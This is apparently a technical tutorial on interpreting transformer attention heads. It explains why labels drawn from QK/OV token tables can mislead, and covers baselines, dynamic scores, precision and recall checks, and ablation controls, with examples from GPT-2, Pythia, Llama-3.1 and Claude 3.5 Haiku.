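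A 2026 experiment with a small character-level transformer trained on Nietzsche found a head whose attention doesn't match the label its OV table suggests. The head promotes a closing bracket when it attends to an opening one, which suggests the label "closes brackets". To fit that label, it would have to attend to brackets that are still open. On a few handwritten test strings, it instead attended to the most recent opening bracket, even if it was already closed. In "A (B (C) D", the head attended more to the second opening bracket, which is closed, than to the first, which is still open. Its output is still correct in this case because the text needs another closing bracket. After "A (B) C", the same behaviour would presumably promote a closing bracket that the text doesn't need, an error that a test with only unclosed brackets would miss.

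In other heads, nearly everything distinctive is on the attention side. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came after it, and copies that token. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does something similar with rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. The main query-side feature is for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature is for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side just copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. They also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". If the OV sides of these heads work the same way, their tables would all show copying and would not show what each head matches.

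Even two ordinary induction heads can act under different conditions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small on passages where at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. They then replaced one of the matching tokens so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token it would normally copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43. The label "induction head" fits both heads, although only head 5.5 works well with a short match.

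### Combinations that two tables can't rule out

Adding a QK table to the OV table helps, but the two can still misrepresent what a head does with three tokens. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". To promote the last word of both phrases, a head must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and map "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Its output for "keep" doesn't depend on which query token is attending, so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

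Suppose that the head gives "keep" 60% of its attention from "in" and 40% from "at", and that its OV entries are 5 for "mind" and 4 for "bay". Multiplying the attention by the entry gives the amount it adds to each logit:

| Query token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| at | 2.0 | 1.6 |

After "keep … at", the head promotes "mind" more than "bay". The attention only scales the head's output, so "mind" ranks above "bay" in both rows. Other parts of the model can correct this, for example by promoting "bay" whenever the current token is "at".

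The two tables support all four combinations equally well, but a reader would naturally see only the two familiar phrases and might conclude that the head has learned both. Anyone who joins a QK table to an OV table should therefore list the strange combinations along with the sensible ones.

### A line-width head with two other functions

Researchers often discover a head while studying one task and name it after that task. Luger and colleagues examined two such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text. Earlier work had found that one of them, in an early layer, helps the model track the width of a line. The head attends from one line break to the previous one and uses information from character-counting heads in the layer below.

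The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". On general text, the head also attends from the second of these tokens to the first. It does the same for long words that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpretability", which becomes "interpret" and "ability". Together with the behaviour already described, these account for most of the examples that the researchers saw.

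Attention patterns that look different could still reflect a single operation. To check this, the researchers took the token pairs with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's query vectors, key vectors and outputs. The researchers are therefore fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat the method as a source of hypotheses because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect attention. The head's behaviours on years and long words also seem closely related, since in both cases it connects pieces of one written unit. A stronger test, which nobody has done for the line-width head, would be to replace it with three simpler heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce its output.

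A full list of a head's behaviours can still describe one of them wrongly. The attention patterns and the features both suggested that the year behaviour covers 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain why it stops at 1986.

The exception covers 13 of 1,000 years, so a test of 20 randomly chosen years would miss it about 77% of the time. It probably matters more in practice than its small share of years would suggest, because years such as 1990 and 1995 are common in modern text. Testing the whole range was easy here, and it revealed the exception when the individual examples hadn't.

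### An answer-selection head that turned out to be more general

Earlier work had linked the second head, in a middle layer, to answering multiple-choice questions. It attended to the correct answer and copied its letter. For this head, the vectors formed one continuous cloud with no clusters, and the top examples from general text gave only a vague idea of what the head does.

Features were more informative. The OV side always copied content from the attended position. The QK side matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features for being about to produce such content. This happened in multiple-choice questions, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues therefore suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

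The answer-selection head uses different features in these cases, which could mean that it has many functions with a similar form. The researchers projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for its closest neighbours. These neighbours also marked relevant content in other settings, although they were nearly unrelated to each other in the residual stream. For the line-width head, the closest neighbours of a year feature were all about years. This contrast supports the researchers' best guess that the answer-selection head has one general function, though they aren't fully convinced.

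The original label was too narrow, but it gave a clear prediction to test. The new label, "relevant content", is harder to test because it could describe almost anything that a head copies. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they have examined only a few examples and lack a description precise enough to check against every one.

### A place-name head and a rule that fits only some text

The head whose top tokens are mostly place names, with some people and sports teams, is also in a middle layer. The details of what it attends to don't fit the label "connects places with people and teams". The head attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", even though the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

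They guessed that the head attends to whatever doesn't belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country when one is actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The weights support the rule. In the residual stream, a country's vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the vectors of its own cities. After the head's query and key projections, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives the country's own cities low attention scores, which leaves the foreign city with a higher score by comparison.

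On natural text, the rule works less well. Some of the head's top examples don't involve places, and in others all the places are from the same region. For many more, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the rule applied. They conclude that they have identified only part of what the head does with places. The 98% is a reliable result for sentences of that form, but it doesn't show how much of the head's ordinary behaviour the rule explains.

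The tokens in a table can be misleading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, the place-name head gives 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A token table would list this as Ivory → a, which looks like noise. But an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features for Zambia at the position of "a", and the place-name head was responding to those features.

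Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, reduced it to 0.10. This fits the idea that the head attends weakly between places that belong together. However, the median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so most of the attention disappeared even when the new country, like Ivory Coast, didn't match Zambia. Something about Ivory Coast itself seems to matter, and the rule doesn't explain it.

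Before dismissing a row that pairs a content word with a common word like "a", it's worth checking what earlier layers have written at that position. An unusually clean result on artificial sentences is also a reason to check ordinary text again, as the researchers did here.

### How many heads are polysemantic

Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer. Each feature's vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ has one slice for each head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

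$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

One of the researchers then examined the ten features with the highest share for each head. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130 make up about 90% of the total, so the researchers estimate that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated functions.

This criterion is strict. The researchers judged about 80% of a sample of features to be interpretable. If a single uninterpretable feature disqualified a head, and the top features were no easier to interpret than the sample, a head's chance of passing would be at most $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so only about 15 heads would pass even if every head had a single function. Kissane and colleagues also warn that they may have missed some patterns and that some features may be misleading. "At least 90%" therefore seems too confident,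 although it's quite plausible that most heads have more than one function.

A test without autoencoders confirmed the finding for one head. The features for head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. The researchers built a dataset for each task and removed each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing head 10.2 increased the model's errors the most on both tasks.

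None of Elhelo and Geva's 20 relations would detect the completion of web links, so their much lower figures for heads with several functions aren't a contradiction. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) instead strengthens a head's attention between chosen tokens to see whether translations improve. Some heads helped with several kinds of relation and in more than one language direction. This test shows what a head can contribute, which may not be what it normally does.

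If several rows in a table don't fit the head's label but resemble each other, the head may have more than one function. Rows that don't fit the label and have nothing in common are more likely to be noise.

### What token pairs can't express

Even a table with every entry of $M$ would miss some functions. For example, the line-width head's attention connects one line break to another, but its function depends on the number of characters between them, which no token pair contains. The table would also miss the function of heads that read from a fixed distance, because token pairs don't contain that distance either.

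A head can also score one kind of token above another, so that it attends to the first kind when it is present and to the second kind otherwise. Luger and colleagues note that they have studied only single connections between two tokens, which can't reveal this order of priority. A list of top pairs can't reveal it either.

Token-pair tables are less able to describe heads in early layers, perhaps because, as Elhelo and Geva suggest, these layers compute general-purpose information for later ones. Features can still describe these heads. In the first four layers of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues mostly found features for single tokens, pairs of adjacent tokens and other simple syntactic patterns.

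A function can also be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides a model's weights into components without assuming that each belongs to one head, and reports that the components in attention layers usually span several. Its examples include the previous-token behaviour and one that moves information from the previous syntactic boundary. A few months earlier, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to see in any one head and becomes clear only when several are combined. That is a narrower category, which excludes heads that visibly share a behaviour.

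### Whether a position still represents its token

A more general objection is that, after a few layers, the vector at a position no longer represents the token originally there. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *LLMs Explain't*, a post-mortem of their own project. They had hoped to learn how models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", from which tokens attend to which. They found that by the middle layers, the vector at a position pointed in a substantially different direction from its original embedding. They also shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, yet the attention maps still appeared to have linguistic structure.

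The second result is a good reason not to trust an attention map just because it looks sensible. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either result, so it's hard to tell how large the effects were. They also didn't test OV tables.

The change in direction is less damaging to OV tables than it may seem. Write the vector at a position as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{e}_s + \mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is everything that earlier layers have added. Leaving aside layer norm, the head's contribution to the logits at full attention is

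$$\mathbf{x}W_{VO}U = \mathbf{m}_s + \mathbf{r}W_{VO}U$$

If $\mathbf{r}$ is three times as long as $\mathbf{e}_s$ and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{x}$ and the original embedding is only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, but the token's row of $M$ is still fully present in the output. The second term may be large enough to change which targets rank highest, as the features written at "a" changed the place-name head's attention. Whether it is can vary between heads and texts, and can't be determined from a similarity score alone. The translation study, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, reports that the behaviour of a few heads fits the view that token identity persists through the layers, but that such heads aren't widespread.

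The other half of the project tried to use words' embeddings to predict the properties that people associate with those words. On one dataset, the predictions scored 0.25 out of a possible 1, but the method can reach only 0.27 there even when it receives the correct properties as input. Shuffled properties scored 0.10, and replacing the correct categories with random ones reduced the score only to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly as high as the real ones, which seems exaggerated for 0.10 against 0.25. The small effect of the wrong categories is more convincing, and it shows that a respectable overall score can hide a failure on the relation that the researchers wanted to study.

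### Stating the scope of a label

Partial labels can still be useful. The notes *Attention Head Labels* describe them as hypotheses about a head's computation that suggest experiments. For instance, if a head seems to copy names, removing it should affect the copying of names. A label can suggest such experiments even if it covers a small part of what the head does, as long as it includes the conditions under which it holds.

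For head 8.11, "copies names" could become "promotes a name when it attends to one, which depends on the prompt". For the place-name head, a defensible label would be "in a list of cities followed by a country, attends to the city that doesn't belong". Both are longer and less impressive than the usual labels, but they rule out more mistakes. The second also makes clear that the evidence is about attention, not what the head writes.

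But a label can include only the limits that researchers have found. Before anyone tried every year in the prompt, labelling the line-width head "connects the two tokens of years from 1000 to 1999" would have seemed careful about scope.

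## Checking a label against chance and against the head's output

Several tests of a label don't require changing the model. Those that take the least work use only the weights and can show that a mapping is no better than chance. Others run the model on short prompts or ordinary text and can show that the head's output rarely or never matches its table. Repeating the labelling with other texts or another method takes the most work, and shows how much the label depends on the choice of text or method.

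### Random matrices as a baseline

A head needs to map only 15% of the pairs correctly to count as implementing a relation. Because related tokens have similar embeddings, almost any matrix might reach that threshold. Elhelo and Geva tested this with random matrices. For each layer, they drew as many matrices as the layer has heads, from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation matched the averages for the layer's real $W_{VO}$ matrices. They then scored these matrices on every relation.

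In five of the six models, no random matrix passed the threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. If the random matrices are a fair comparison, about 2% of GPT-2 xl's relation heads passed by chance.

Even five passes are more than we would expect if hits were independent. A given target has a 10 in 50,257 chance of reaching the top ten of a random row. GPT-2 xl has 43 country-to-capital pairs, so a matrix needs 7 hits to pass, which independent hits would produce less than once in $10^{18}$ matrices. The five passes presumably occurred because related words rank high together, which is the effect the baseline is meant to capture.

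The baseline matches the size of the real weights but not their rank. A matrix of independent random numbers has full rank, 1,600 in GPT-2 xl, while a real head's $W_{VO}$ has rank 64. A random matrix of rank 64 might pass more often by chance, because it maps its inputs into a much smaller space, where unrelated words are more likely to end up close together. Multiplying two random matrices with the shapes of $W_V$ and $W_O$ would match the real rank and be a stricter test.

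*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* has a similar problem with its baseline. The study compares the overlap between two heads' weights with the overlap expected between random subspaces, which for GPT-2 small averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ dimensions out of 64. Even for the kind of pairing closest to random, the spread of overlaps differs noticeably from the spread expected for random subspaces. The study therefore advises caution with significance tests that use this baseline and suggests that one built from the observed weights would be better.

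### Shuffling the pairs

Comparison with random matrices also can't rule out a head that promotes the right kind of target regardless of the source token. Suppose a head in Pythia promotes the same ten capitals for every country. With 32 pairs and $k = 10$, it scores 10/32, or 31%, on country to capital, about twice the threshold. In Llama-3.1, with 45 pairs and $k = 25$, a head like this could score 56%, which is more than the 49% of the best capital head in Llama-3.1 8B. The label "maps countries to capitals" would be wrong for both hypothetical heads, because their output doesn't depend on the country.

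A simple control is to give every country a wrong capital and score the same head again. The indiscriminate head would score the same as before, while a head that maps countries to their capitals would drop close to zero. This control takes almost no computation and would be worth reporting next to every relation score.

Some relations have a partial control. Elhelo and Geva test the word-to-first-letter and word-to-last-letter relations on the same words, and a head that promoted letters regardless of the word would tend to score well on both. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best head for first letters scores 0.89, but no head scores above 0.27 for last letters, so the first-letter head very likely responds to the word. The noun-to-pronoun relation has no such control. Its targets are a few pronouns, so a head that always promoted "they" would pass if "they" were the right answer for 15% of the nouns.

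### Chance and free-form labels

These baselines work because the relation is fixed before anyone looks at the head. A free-form label, however, is chosen only after the explainer model has been given the table, and from an unlimited number of possible descriptions. Even if no random matrix maps countries to capitals, GPT-4o might still describe some pattern in the tables that random matrices produce.

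An equivalent test would run the full MAPS procedure on random matrices, give the resulting tables to the same explainer with the same prompt, and count how often it describes a pattern. Elhelo and Geva don't report such a control, but their human study offers a rough substitute. By the reconstruction given earlier, GPT-4o described a pattern for 47 (36%) of the 131 heads in which the annotators saw none. Tables from random matrices would give a rate that doesn't depend on the annotators' judgment.

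A second control keeps a real table's sources and targets but shuffles which targets go with which source. Head 22.13 of Pythia 6.9B shows why this is useful. The shuffled column below is an illustration.

| Source token | Some of its real top targets | Targets after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| periodontal | dental, dentist | eye, ocular |
| retinal | eye, ocular | skin, dermat |
| psori | skin, dermat | knee, knees |
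| ACL | knee, knees | dental, dentist |

GPT-4o labelled the head as associating anatomical or medical terms with "related medical terminology". This label fits the shuffled table almost as well as the real one, so it misses the head's most specific feature. The label "maps a medical term to the part of the body it concerns" fits only the real table. If an explainer writes the same label for both tables, the label describes the table's vocabulary rather than the mapping.

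### Comparing static and dynamic scores

A mapping that beats chance in the weights may not appear in the head's output. To check this, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on four short prompts containing the source token ⟨s⟩: "This is a document about ⟨s⟩", "No ⟨s⟩ means no", "The story of ⟨s⟩ contains" and "When I think about ⟨s⟩ I think about". They didn't use the source token by itself because it would be the first token and could become an attention sink.

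Elhelo and Geva took each head's output at the source token's position, $\mathbf{y}_s$, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the expected target was among the top $k$ tokens. The dynamic score is the share of pairs that pass, which makes it the relation score with the head's actual output, $\mathbf{y}_s U$, in place of the row $\mathbf{m}_s$. They then correlated the static and dynamic scores across all the heads in a model, once with the head's normal attention and once with its attention restricted to the source token. The restricted version mainly tests whether the token's row of $M$ still predicts the output after earlier layers have added to the vector at that position. The normal version also depends on where the head attends.

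| Model | Relation | Correlation, restricted attention | Correlation, normal attention | Highest static score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to homophone | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
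| Pythia 6.9B | Copying, all four prompts | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Copying, first prompt only | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

For most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlations are strong in both columns. This is good evidence that a head's weights contain information about what it writes, even after many layers have changed the vectors it reads.

Elhelo and Geva point out that some of the weak correlations belong to relations that no head implements well. For example, the best head for work to location (as in chef → kitchen) gets only about 5 of 48 pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best head for homophones scores even lower, yet the correlation for that relation is 0.85.

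Elhelo and Geva suggest that when the correlation drops with normal attention, as it does for last letters, heads may be switching operation depending on context. A simpler possibility is that the head attends mostly to other tokens and its output mixes in what it reads there. The dynamic score can't distinguish between these explanations, but measuring how much attention the source token receives would help.

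The setting is also favourable. The prompts are short, and in the first one the source token comes last, so little else competes for the head's attention. More importantly, the query token and the source token are the same. In the earlier example "The visa lasts one week, not one", the head has to attend to "week" from a later position. A head could do well on Elhelo and Geva's prompts without ever attending to "week" from any other position.

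### Sources with several tokens

The relation datasets include only single-token words, which leaves out many countries and names. Elhelo and Geva therefore built datasets for 11 relations with multi-token sources and repeated the test with the first prompt on GPT-2 xl, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B. The static scores still came from the single-token pairs, so the test shows whether those scores predict how heads treat multi-token sources.

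The correlation is mostly about as high for multi-token sources as for single-token ones. In 53 of 64 comparisons, it was higher or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it was up to 0.13 lower but still at least 0.63. For country to capital in Pythia 12B with normal attention, it was 0.85 for single-token sources and 0.87 for multi-token ones. This is probably because earlier layers have already assembled the whole name at its last token by the time these heads read it.

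The 53 cases in which the correlation was at most 0.05 lower include some where it was already low. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, it went from 0.34 to 0.32, and for last letters in Pythia 12B, it went from 0.11 to 0.09. In these cases, the static score was a poor guide to the head's output both before and after the drop.

### Why a correlation doesn't confirm a single head

A correlation across heads shows that a method works on average. Most heads score close to zero on any given relation, both statically and dynamically, so their two scores agree, but this agreement is not evidence about the heads that have labels.

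Suppose that, of a model's 1,000 heads, 990 score 0 on both measures, nine score 0.8 on both, and one has a static score of 0.8 but a dynamic score of 0. The correlation is 0.95, the same as for name copying in Llama-3.1 8B, although one of the ten labelled heads doesn't perform the labelled operation on these prompts. In a real but milder case, head 8.11 of GPT-2 small has a static score of 0.88 and a dynamic score of 0.23 on the first prompt.

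A correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. If every head's dynamic score were a quarter of its static score, the correlation would be 1. The p-values that Elhelo and Geva report, all below $10^{-127}$ for Llama-3.1 8B, only show that the correlations aren't zero. Anyone who wants to rely on one head's label needs that head's own dynamic score, preferably measured on several kinds of prompt.

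### The output on ordinary text

Results on ordinary text can be much less tidy than results on short prompts. In GPT-2 small, the tokens most closely associated with head 10.6's output weights include many about politics, but this doesn't show that the head makes political words more likely. To check the heads' actual outputs, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* projected them to the vocabulary on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and averaged the resulting token probabilities for each head. The paper found nothing meaningful, and explains that many of the contexts were unrelated to the head's top tokens.

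The reading of head 10.6 could still be right, because averaging over all text would hide any function the head performs only occasionally. A check on ordinary text therefore has to separate the cases the label covers from those it doesn't.

### Precision and recall on unseen text

One way to do this is to treat the label as a classifier. Take a random sample of positions from text that played no part in making the table. Let $N_{\text{pred}}$ be the number of positions at which the head should write a certain kind of output according to the label. Let $N_{\text{strong}}$ be the number at which the head writes a strong output of any kind, using a cut-off chosen in advance. Finally, let $N_{\text{fit}}$ be the number that belong to both groups and at which the output is also of the right kind. Then

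$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_{\text{fit}}}{N_{\text{pred}}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{N_{\text{fit}}}{N_{\text{strong}}}$$

Precision measures how often the head does what the label implies. Recall measures how much of the head's activity the label accounts for.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the head writes a strong output at 200 of 10,000 sampled positions. At each of the 20 positions with the strongest output, the query token is a number and the head maps a time period to a longer one. All three labels below fit all 20 positions.

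| Label | Positions covered | Outputs that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps time periods to longer ones | 500 | 50 | 10% | 25% |
| Maps time periods to longer ones when the query token is a number | 60 | 48 | 80% | 24% |
| Maps words to related words | 9,000 | 190 | 2% | 95% |

The first label fails because the head doesn't respond to most of the time periods in its input, and because three quarters of its strong outputs concern something else. Adding the condition about numbers, as the second label does, fixes the precision and barely lowers recall. The third label covers nearly everything the head does, but only because it is broad enough to cover nearly anything. The second is the most useful of the three, as long as whoever publishes it also reports that it covers only 24% of the head's strong outputs. The rest may belong to another function, which would need its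 own label.

Tests that use equal numbers of top examples and random ones can make precision look much better than it is. In the ACC++ study by Franco and colleagues, for a description with the median GPT-2 small scores, the judge accepted 17 of 20 top passages and 9 of 20 random ones, an accuracy of 70%. If the signal is strong in 1% of ordinary passages and the judge accepts those as readily as the top ones, then out of 10,000 passages it would accept 85 of the 100 with a strong signal and 4,455 of the other 9,900, for a precision of about 2%.

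If a head writes strongly at only 2% of positions, 100 random positions will contain about two examples. It's more efficient to draw one random sample from the positions the label covers, to estimate precision, and another from the positions where the head writes strongly, to estimate recall. An estimate of 80% from 50 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, which is narrow enough to separate a good label from a poor one. Whoever decides which positions a label covers should see only the text, since knowing what the head wrote would make it easy to apply the label too loosely.

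### How labels change with the text

If repeating the procedure on other text gives a different label, at least one of the two labels is incomplete. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, measured how often this happens for labels that describe the shape of a head's attention pattern rather than the token pairs it maps. The study's design is still useful for token-pair labels because it varies the text, its length and the scoring rule separately.

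Ermakov compared every head in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B with nine template shapes on 20 Wikipedia passages. The templates include bands along the diagonal, blocks, and an "arrowhead", in which one position receives attention from all the others. The method can reorder the positions to improve the fit, and it labels each head with the template that fits best. The arrowhead is the shape of an attention sink, and it accounts for 67–80% of the labels on 512-token passages.

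Heads whose most common label was the arrowhead received that label on an average of 96–99% of the 20 passages, while other heads received their most common label on only 64–74%. Similarly, the most common label stayed the same between 128 and 512 tokens for 91–95% of all heads, but for only 70–77% once Ermakov left out the heads that were arrowheads at both lengths. The high overall figures therefore come mostly from the least informative label. A study of token-pair labels should likewise report stability separately for uninformative labels such as "copies the token".

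The labels also depended on the method. When Ermakov kept the positions in their original order, 3.5% of the labels changed in GPT-2, 6.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 23.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B figure comes mainly from five passages in which the sink wasn't the first token, where over 80% of the labels changed. For long texts, a shortcut that scored a random 128 of the 512 positions agreed with the full result only about 40% of the time.

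Stable labels can also be wrong. Ermakov built artificial heads of four known types and labelled 20 examples of each. All 20 heads in which tokens attended mainly to themselves received the same wrong label, a band four positions wide on either side of the diagonal. The correct template, the diagonal alone, was one of the nine available, but the band contains the diagonal and fitted the noise slightly better. Repeating the labelling would not reveal this kind of error, but testing the method on heads with a known function can.

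### How labels change with the method

Published labels for well-known heads can also change when researchers measure the heads again. The study of how GPT-2 small fills in a missing name labelled heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* recomputed the scores, found that head 0.5 scored highest, and listed it in place of head 0.10.

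They also found that the model has many more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads. They added the previous-token or induction label to any unlabelled head that ranked in the top ten for that class. A top-ten rule is convenient, but it fixes the length of the list in advance, so a head can gain or lose its label because of how other heads score.

Another addition, head 4.7, stood out because its weights overlap with those of many heads before and after it. This suggested that it reads information from the current position and passes it on, and its attention pattern confirmed that each position attends mostly to itself. The attention pattern was needed because weight overlap alone doesn't identify what a head does.

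Elhelo and Geva compared their relation scores with published labels for GPT-2 medium, leaving out five heads whose labels they found unexplained. The scores recovered all the other heads that an earlier study had described as copying names or finding capitals. They also flagged 31 more heads as copying names and 15 more as finding capitals. These extra heads could be errors, which would make the scores' precision rather poor, or discoveries, since the published lists cover only heads that matter for particular tasks. Only tests of the individual heads can settle which.

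Two methods can also give a head different labels when both labels are correct. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 has a published label for suppressing names, but it also scores high as an induction head. The projection-kernel study kept only the first label because it allowed one class per head. Listing every label whose score passes the threshold would avoid such disagreements.

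## Removing or replacing the head to test its label

A label can correctly predict what a head writes even if the model doesn't need the output, which comparing tables with outputs can't reveal. The heads that map nouns to pronouns in Llama-3.1 8B may be an example. Their static scores predict their outputs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 under normal attention. But when Elhelo and Geva removed the 35 heads with the highest scores for this relation, including all eight that pass their threshold, the model still chose the right pronoun 98% of the time, as it had before.

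To find out whether a model uses a head, researchers have to change the head. They can remove its output and see which tasks the model does worse on, or replace part of the head with something simpler that follows the label and see whether the model still works.

### Removing all the heads for a relation

Elhelo and Geva ran removal experiments on 13 relations. For each one, they wrote a prompt that requires the relation, such as "The capital of ⟨s⟩ is", and ranked the heads by relation score. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero, adding heads until accuracy reached zero, no heads with a score above zero were left, or they had removed 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B).

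The first control removed the same number of random heads from outside the target relation's set, with results averaged over five draws. The second removed the target relation's heads but tested the model on up to five other relations. Each of these had to share less than 15% of the target relation's heads, and the model's accuracy on it before the removal had to be within 20 percentage points of its accuracy on the target.

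| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B | Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Noun to pronoun | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to first letter | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.67 |
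| GPT-2 xl | Object to superclass | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |
| GPT-2 xl | Word to first letter | 62 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04, 0.15 |

The result for capitals in Pythia 12B is about as clear as such a test can be. Without the labelled heads, the model loses the ability completely but performs the two control tasks as well as before. Removing random heads instead makes almost no difference.

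The comparative heads (big → bigger) are less specific, because removing them also lowers the score on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. The prompt may be partly responsible. It gives two worked examples joined by arrows, "lovely-> lovelier; edgy-> edgier", before the test word, and nine of the 13 relations have prompts in this style. If some of the 150 heads work out the task from examples, removing them would lower the score on any task in this format.

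The evidence is weak for the object-to-superclass relation (tiger → animal) in GPT-2 xl. Removing the heads with this label lowers accuracy by 0.39 on the target task and by 0.30 on the control task, so most of the damage could be general. Removing random heads lowers accuracy by only 0.01, so the label would have looked well supported if that had been the only control.

The test provides little evidence either way for first letters in GPT-2 xl. The model is right only 18% of the time before any heads are removed, so its accuracy can't drop much, and only 4 of the 62 removed heads pass the 15% threshold.

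The second control is also missing for 7 of the 20 relations tested in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl, because no other relation met the conditions. An average over several control tasks can hide serious damage to one of them. For first letters in Llama-3.1 8B, the average control accuracy after removal is 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across five tasks, so removal must have damaged some tasks far more than others.

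### Why random heads aren't enough

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a problem similar to the one with the object-to-superclass result. It identified the components that matter most for each of six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own components usually lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and type, but removing another task's components lowered it about as much. The difference between removing the task's own components and another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the components and 5.4 points with another. Many of the shared components are MLPs, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to sets of heads. But it does show that removing a set of components can hurt a task much more than removing a random set, even when the components have little to do with that task in particular.

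Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, reports a similar failure for heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words, a simple kind of copying that induction heads perform, and the model was GPT-2 small. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose individual removal hurt performance most, then measured their effect on the other half. On average, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for five random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers.

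Huang then compared the damage to copying with the damage to an arithmetic task. For the five heads, the damage to copying was greater by 0.139, but random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference in about 8% of draws. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it in 27% of draws. The effect on copying is real, but there is no good evidence that it is specific to copying.

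Most tests of a label would be better if, like this one, they compared the labelled heads with others from the same layers and measured log-probability. Elhelo and Geva drew their random heads from the whole model, while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so part of the difference could be due to depth. GPT-2 small gets none of the arithmetic questions right, so its accuracy can't fall, but the log-probability of the right answer can. Log-probability would also have made the first-letter test in GPT-2 xl more informative.

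### From a set of heads to one head
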